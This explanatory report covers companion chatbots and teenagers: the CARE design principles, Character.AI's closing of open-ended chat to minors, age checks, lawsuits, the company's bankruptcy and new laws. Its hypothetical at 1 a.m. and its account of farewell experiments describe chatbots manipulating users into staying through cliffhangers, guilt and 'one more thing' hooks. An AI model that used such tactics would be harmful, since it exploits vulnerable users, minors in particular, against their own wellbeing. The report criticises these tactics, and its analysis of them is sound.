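Kirk and colleagues came closer to testing warmth by varying how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship. According to Rauh and colleagues, that study found that people felt more distress at separation when the chatbot was more relationship-seeking. That distress is one reason people might return, but it isn't a measure of how long they chat.

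Not everyone who tries a companion chatbot keeps using it. In the follow-up to *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, only 14 of 65 people had kept chatting, while 40 of 65 had kept playing word games. Design probably matters most for people who already want what a companion offers.

### The four CARE principles

In response to the teenagers' posts, Namvarpour and colleagues proposed CARE, a set of four design principles: Comprehensive Needs, Attachment-awareness, Respectful Empathy and Ease of Exit. They built it from two earlier approaches.

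The first three principles draw on attachment-informed design, which Gabriela Marcu and Jina Huh-Yoo proposed in 2023 for digital mental health support. Under this approach, designers should start from needs such as safety and connection, and remember that people's relationships range from supportive to harmful. They should also consider how users see themselves and others, and offer help without labeling it as treatment.

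Ease of Exit comes from work by Heather O'Brien and colleagues on designing for disengagement. They describe stopping in terms of how the person feels and how much control they have. A boy who closes the app after finishing a chapter is satisfied and in control. He is neither if an update removes his favorite character.

The Comprehensive Needs proposal is based on the finding that teenagers who explained why they used Character.AI mentioned emotional support far more often than fun. Namvarpour and colleagues conclude that designers must plan for more than the advertised use. Their example is a Taco Bell ordering chatbot that a customer asked for 18,000 waters. In a companion app, a boy might interrupt a pirate adventure to tell the captain that his parents are divorcing. Designers should prepare for this by involving teenagers and mental health professionals from the beginning and testing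 conversations that go wrong.

Attachment-awareness is based on the finding that some teenagers had created characters to replace a missing parent or a lost partner. A designer from a stable home may assume that every user has someone better to talk to, and write a stock refusal for anyone who becomes too attached. The researchers think such a refusal can deepen a teenager's isolation. If a girl asks a character to be her father, it could instead respond seriously to the wish, and later ask whether there is an aunt or a coach she finds easy to talk to.

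Respectful Empathy addresses the guilt and grief that teenagers felt toward characters. The chatbot should be supportive but honest about being software, and should avoid flattery. Namvarpour and colleagues suggest that it instead point to something the user has done, such as sticking with a difficult assignment. They also recommend consistency, citing a study in which users liked it when a chatbot remembered a health complaint and asked about it later.

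Ease of Exit has the most specific proposals, because many teenagers wanted to stop and could not. Namvarpour and colleagues suggest several tools:

- Natural stopping points let a user finish a thought or a scene before leaving.
- Saved conversations let them leave without losing their place.
- Usage tracking shows them how much time they spend.
- Emotional check-ins help them notice how they feel.
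- Personalized limits let them decide in advance when to stop.
- Anonymous peer groups let them hear how others cut down.

The researchers prefer these to lockouts and other restrictions that a company imposes, which they say undermine autonomy. When a company has to remove something, they want it to explain the change and offer alternatives. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes a user who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a companion when an update abruptly made it colder. The user felt rejected and manipulated, grieved, and quit altogether, which may have been good for them despite the pain.

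### A goodnight at 1 a.m.

Suppose a 15-year-old girl has spent the evening in a story with a chatbot character, a knight called Kael. She has mentioned a biology test, and at 1 a.m. she types that she has to sleep. To keep her there, the software could have Kael catch her sleeve and admit that there is something he never told her about her brother. The line is good enough that she asks what he means, and his answer starts a new scene. If she leaves anyway, the app sends her a notification at 7 a.m. that Kael hardly slept.

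Under CARE, Kael would wish her goodnight and good luck with the test, without asking her to stay or saying he will miss her. The app would save the story at the castle gate and send nothing overnight. If she had set a midnight limit, it could remind her at ten to twelve and help her end the scene. After four late nights in a week, it could wait until the next afternoon to show her the times and ask whether she wanted to change anything. Asking her at 1 a.m. how she feels would be a mistake, because the question would also invite her to keep talking.

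The principles do not settle every detail. Under Respectful Empathy, the app should be honest that the knight is software, but having him say so would interrupt the story, so the app could say it outside the scene. Saving the story makes it easier for her to leave, but it also gives her a reason to come back, as a television cliffhanger does. That may be fine for a girl who enjoys the story and sleeps enough, but less so for one who has tried to quit by deleting the app three times.

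### The September extension

In the September 2026 preprint, Namvarpour and colleagues apply the four broad CARE principles to each of the three parts of perceived reciprocity, the sense that the chatbot takes part in the relationship. This gives twelve more specific design rules. Under Ease of Exit, the chatbot should not use its responsiveness to prolong a conversation, users should be able to delete or reset its memory, and a character should never express jealousy or distress when a user leaves.

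The last of these rules improves on the original framework, which relied more on honesty. Kael's sadness would pressure the girl even if a notice under the chat said he was not real.

The researchers also propose a "companion harness", a layer of software around the language model that would control what it remembers, which role it plays and what it may do. The harness could check each reply before the user sees it and block farewells that rely on guilt or fear of missing out. A user could pause the relationship without deleting anything, erase only some memories, or take chosen ones to another model. Many of the parts already exist, but the researchers have not built or tested the full harness. Moving the data may not be enough to preserve the companion, as one user thought a character recreated on another service would not feel like the same one.

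### How well the proposals stand up

Nobody in the Drexel study tried a chatbot designed according to CARE. Namvarpour and colleagues support Ease of Exit with research on other products. Video game players were less frustrated when they could save or pause before leaving, and gentle prompts helped teenagers use social media more deliberately. Both findings are encouraging, but they may not carry over to companion chatbots, which can ask users to stay.

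The farewell experiment provides more direct evidence, although De Freitas and colleagues did not design it to test CARE. Their neutral reply wished people a calm and peaceful day, much as Kael would. People who received it left after 16 seconds on average, compared with 98 seconds for those told there was one more thing. Removing such hooks would therefore probably help people leave when they mean to, but it would not help a teenager who never says goodbye.

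Researchers do not appear to have published a trial of break reminders in companion chatbots. Shen and colleagues cite promising work on monitoring and reflective prompts for compulsive smartphone use, but a reminder in a companion app may interrupt someone who is confiding rather than scrolling. Timing reminders by session length could also be a mistake. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, suggests that frequency of use and changes in use over time are better signs of dependence than session length. A reminder after an hour without a break would miss a teenager who opens the app forty times a day for five minutes each time. A trial could randomly assign willing users to no reminder, a reminder after a fixed time, or a limit they had chosen themselves, and compare their sleep and total use over several weeks.

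CARE recommends some of the qualities that make companions hard to leave, which is a more basic problem. A chatbot that remembers a health complaint and asks about it makes its user feel valued, which is a good reason to come back. In April, Namvarpour and colleagues warned about pleasant but hollow interactions and relied on designers' sensitivity to avoid them. In September they gave more practical advice, which was to let users control what the chatbot remembers and not to use memory to make a character seem irreplaceable. They also acknowledged that greater ownership of a companion might intensify attachment or make its loss feel more personal. They wanted researchers who test these ideas to measure the benefits users value as well as the harms.

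CARE could also cost companies money, because many companion apps earn more from advertising, subscriptions or purchases when people stay longer. Namvarpour and colleagues hold designers responsible for young users' well-being and want them to question engagement as a measure of success, but they do not explain why a company would accept less engagement. They do observe that strict filters drove some teenagers away.

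In De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, begging and physical restraint made people much more inclined to quit the app, so a company has reason to remove these tactics. The promise of one more thing held people longest without making them more inclined to quit, so a company acting in its own interest would probably keep it.

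## Closing open-ended chat to minors, and the new laws

While the Drexel researchers were proposing gentler designs, Character.AI announced on October 29, 2025, that users under 18 would lose its main product, open-ended chat with characters, by November 25. The search for the April study ended on April 8, more than seven months before that deadline, so none of the 318 posts is a reaction to the restriction. The teenagers who left over filters were complaining about earlier, smaller changes.

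### What changed for users under 18

In open-ended chat, a user can type anything and the character will answer for as long as the user likes. Fortune (2025) reported that Character.AI would first limit minors to two hours a day and lower the limit over the following weeks. The initial limit affected only teenagers who chatted for longer than that, and one used to ten hours a day would have lost eight immediately. The final phase began in the United States on November 24 and then extended to other countries, according to TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged*.

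Character.AI attributed the decision to feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. It called the steps "more conservative than our peers" in a statement quoted in Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

Minors could still make videos, stories and streams with the characters. The main replacement was Stories, a visual format in which the user chooses how the plot develops. Stories keeps the characters and the fiction, but a teenager can no longer spend two hours talking to a character about a quarrel at home.

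Internet Matters, a British online safety organization, found that under the restriction minors could still see the opening messages of characters they were unable to chat with, and that some of these messages contained disturbing scenarios.

### How the company checks ages

Character.AI previously relied on the birth date a user entered. The new system starts with a model that predicts a user's age, partly from behavior on the site. The company introduced verification in the United States first, and PiunikaWeb (2025) reported in late November that it was not yet available elsewhere. Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, warned around the time of the change that users could easily enter a fake age.

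If the model predicts that someone is under 18, the company immediately moves that person to the restricted version. To get back, an adult submits a selfie to Persona, an outside verification firm, and then a government ID if the selfie is inconclusive. PiunikaWeb took this description from a company employee's Reddit post. Some adults wrongly classed as minors found no way to submit an ID and had to write to customer support.

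Even a fairly accurate age check makes many mistakes on a platform this large. If 2 million of 21 million accounts belong to minors, a check that misses 10 percent of the minors and wrongly flags 2 percent of the adults would miss 200,000 minors and flag 380,000 adults.

| | Flagged as minors | Treated as adults |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million minors | 1,800,000 | 200,000 |
| 19 million adults | 380,000 | 18,620,000 |

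Selfie and ID checks can help the 380,000 adults, who have a reason to complain. They don't catch the 200,000 minors, because the system treats those users as adults and never asks them for proof. The company could catch more of them by flagging anyone who might be young, but it would then have to ask many more adults for a selfie or an ID. The error rates are invented, but this problem explains why the announcement drew doubts about verification. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported those doubts along with praise from child safety advocates.

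### The lawsuits before the change

Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. According to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, she alleged that the company lacked proper safeguards against an inappropriate relationship with a chatbot, that this relationship caused her son to withdraw from his family, and that the platform responded inadequately when he expressed thoughts of self-harm.

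The parents of 13-year-old Juliana Peralta filed a lawsuit in Colorado in September 2025. Parvez reports in *The hidden dangers of AI therapy for teens* that they alleged a character had contributed to her suicide by validating her despair, deepening her emotional dependence and failing to respond to explicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

Each family made two kinds of claim. The first concerns how the software handled a crisis, and a chat log can largely settle it because it records what the child wrote and how the chatbot replied. The second, that the product made the child dependent and worse off, is as hard to establish in court as in research.

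In January 2026, before a jury had decided either question, Character.AI, its two founders and Google agreed to settle the Garcia case. Google had rehired the founders and licensed some of the technology. The settlement was "in principle", its terms were undisclosed, and the filings contained no admission of liability, according to Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. The Florida court then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

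The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. Duffy does not name the families, but the Peralta case is very probably one of the four. By November 2026, reporters were describing the company's lawsuits over teenagers' self-harm and suicide as settled, and did not mention a reopened case.

Several states had meanwhile begun their own investigation. They identified "potential consumer protection and privacy violations", according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). No court has tested the investigators' conclusion. The lawsuits and the investigation help explain why the company acted, but they do not establish that its chatbots caused the deaths.

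### What happened to the teenagers who lost access

Before the restriction, the company had tried milder measures. It filtered the characters available to minors, limited romantic conversations, gave parents a tool for following their children's use and added notifications about time spent. Karandeep Anand, then the chief executive, said in an interview that these changes had driven away much of the company's under-18 user base and that he expected to lose more. BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids* reprints the interview from TechCrunch.

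Anand's remark suggests that many teenagers were not attached enough to put up with a duller product. But a company's count of under-18 users drops by the same amount whether a teenager stops chatting, moves to another app or opens a new account with an adult's birth date. Only the first is clearly what the restriction was meant to achieve. Anand said it was hard to predict how many would leave and how many would switch to the new formats.

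Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that state attorneys general have since put the number of American accounts at more than 21 million, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. A year after the restriction, about one account in ten still belonged to someone the states counted as a minor. Some of those accounts may have been idle for months, so the figure doesn't show how many teenagers kept using the service.

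There is more testimony about distress than about relief. Namvarpour and colleagues cite outside reports in which many teenagers described confusion, distress or withdrawal when their access ended. Their September preprint includes the user who lost a way of coping because they were a minor, but it combines age limits with adolescent vulnerability in a single theme, so it gives no count of teenagers upset by the restriction. Teenagers who were relieved, or who didn't mind and did something else, also had little reason to write about it or talk to a reporter.

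The restriction did create an opportunity for a much better study. Someone who turned 18 in early November 2025 kept open-ended chat, while someone who turned 18 in late January 2026 lost it for about two months. Two such groups of former heavy users should otherwise be much alike, so researchers could compare their sleep, mood or schoolwork that winter. Some of the younger group would have evaded the age check, which makes the difference between the groups too small, but researchers could correct for that:

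effect of losing access = difference between the groups / share of the younger group who really lost access

If the younger group reported 0.06 standard deviations less loneliness and 60 percent of them had lost access, the reduction among those who lost access would be 0.06 / 0.6 = 0.10 standard deviations. This calculation assumes that the restriction had no effect on those who kept chatting. The result would apply to 17-year-olds and might not hold for 13-year-olds, whose friends and school life are different.

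### Shock and grief against the case for removal

Namvarpour and colleagues use the restriction to support their principle of Ease of Exit, arguing that forced disengagement "can trigger shock rather than relief". Their best evidence is the grief teenagers had already expressed over smaller losses, such as the removal of a single character.

The argument has support from lawyers for the families suing the company. Nolan reports that they worried about the psychological effect of suddenly cutting off young users who had become emotionally dependent. Their concern carries some weight because they had good reason to welcome the restriction.

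Grief at losing a character does not show that the teenager was better off with it. Almost any explanation of these attachments predicts a bad few weeks after a loss. How the teenager is doing three months later matters more, and neither the reports of distress nor the Reddit posts show that. The trial by Zhao and colleagues doesn't show it either, because its participants were adults who had volunteered to give up AI assistants.

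The restriction may also have helped some teenagers who could not quit on their own. Some of those in the April study had asked for help with quitting, or had quit and gone back. A fifteen-year-old who reinstalls the app every time he feels low might be glad to find that he can no longer chat on it. Namvarpour and colleagues would prefer to let him set his own limits, but he already tried that when he deleted the app, and he didn't keep to it.

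The case for removal rests mainly on caution. The alleged harms include deaths, nobody has shown that long sessions of roleplay are safe for a 13-year-old, and the CARE principles remain untested in a working companion chatbot. A company that waited for proof would be testing its product on children in the meantime. But removal also takes something useful from some teenagers, such as a place to rehearse a difficult conversation or comfort on nights when nobody else is awake.

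The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the objection about grief applies only to taking a companion away from someone who already has one. A child who turned 13 in 2026 and had never talked to a character loses no relationship when the company turns her away. For existing users, the objection is mostly about how the companion is removed. Character.AI gave four weeks' notice and a shrinking daily limit, which is less abrupt than the word "sudden" suggests, but four weeks is short for someone who has talked to the same character every night for a year. The September preprint reviews research that recommends giving users notice, help with the transition and a copy of their conversations, all of which a company can do and still close the chats.

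### A voluntary restriction and a new owner

When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, its chief executive cited "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. That explanation doesn't separate the loss of teenage users from the cost of the lawsuits, so other companies can't use it to estimate what a similar restriction would cost them.

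In a filing that month, 40 attorneys general pointed out that the restriction was voluntary. They considered it incomplete and warned that users could get around it or a future buyer could reverse it.

In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), posted on December 2, the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the consumer platform, at more than $32 million. Dupré identifies the bidder's backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Disney also won with a separate bid, which would give it a license to some of the company's technology and other intellectual property. The bankruptcy court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for December 7 and 8, and the company expects to complete them around December 31.

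The announcement includes a promise that the buyer will receive no accounts or data of users under 18, which answers part of the states' objection. But the company can exclude only the accounts it knows or believes belong to minors. If a fourteen-year-old said she was nineteen when she signed up and the age model failed to classify her as a minor, her conversations would presumably go to the buyer along with the adults'. The announcement also includes a general commitment that the buyer will maintain high safety standards, but it doesn't mention whether minors will remain barred from open-ended chat.

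### What the new laws require

A law could require companies to close open-ended chat to minors, but most of the new rules are narrower. California's SB 243, which took effect on January 1, 2026, was among the first state laws written specifically for companion chatbots. It requires operators to maintain and publish a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts and self-harm, including referral to crisis services. Operators must also make clear that the chatbot is software if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human.

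When an operator knows that a user is a minor, SB 243 also requires it to remind the user at least every three hours of continued use that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Operators must take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. Starting in July 2027, operators must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

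Only the break reminder deals directly with dependence, and it is weak. A girl who chats from 10 p.m. to 1 a.m. gets one reminder, at the end. Because the reminder is timed by session length, it also misses frequent short visits. An earlier version of the bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage more use, but legislators dropped that provision.

The federal GUARD Act would go much further. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it on October 28, 2025, the day before Character.AI's announcement. As introduced, it would require companies to verify users' ages and would ban AI companions for minors. It would also create criminal penalties for chatbots that solicit sexual conduct from minors or encourage suicide. The ban would prevent dependence by keeping minors from forming relationships with companion chatbots, so it has the same strengths and drawbacks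 as Character.AI's restriction, except that a new owner could not lift it.

The rules closest to the Drexel proposals are a draft on humanlike AI services that China's internet regulator published in December 2025. Providers could not design a service to induce dependence, would have to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and could not obstruct a user who wants to leave. A character that responds to a goodbye by promising to share one more secret could break the last rule. Minors would need a guardian's consent to use emotional companions.

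| | Dependence | Sexual content | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Break reminders for known minors | Limits on explicit images and sexual suggestions to minors | Crisis procedure and referral |
| GUARD Act, as introduced | Ban on companions for minors | Criminal penalties | Criminal penalties |
| China's draft of December 2025 | Pause reminders; free exit; guardian's consent | Ban on obscene content | A human takes over the conversation |

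In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they test for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. It imposed no other duties, and it can demand this information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The answers could include the companies' own records of what keeps young users chatting, which the audits of companion apps lacked.

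Other states have mostly addressed AI therapy, which Parvez reports Illinois and Nevada restricted in 2025. Those restrictions may not apply to chatbots that play characters such as a knight or a boyfriend. A North Carolina bill from the same year, still pending when Parvez wrote, would require safeguards against fostering emotional dependence.

Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and objects to many of them. Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Ambrose argues that age verification and blanket bans repeat ineffective social media policies and cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose recommends transparency, targeted safeguards and parental controls instead.

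The warning about age verification is reasonable, because even a good check would misclassify many users. Parental controls have a weakness too, since teenagers rarely tell their families about their chatbot use and parents overestimate the existing safeguards, according to research cited by Namvarpour and colleagues. Milder rules also depend on knowing a user's age. The break reminders and sexual content limits in SB 243 apply only to users the operator knows are minors, so a fourteen-year-old who has passed as an adult gets neither.
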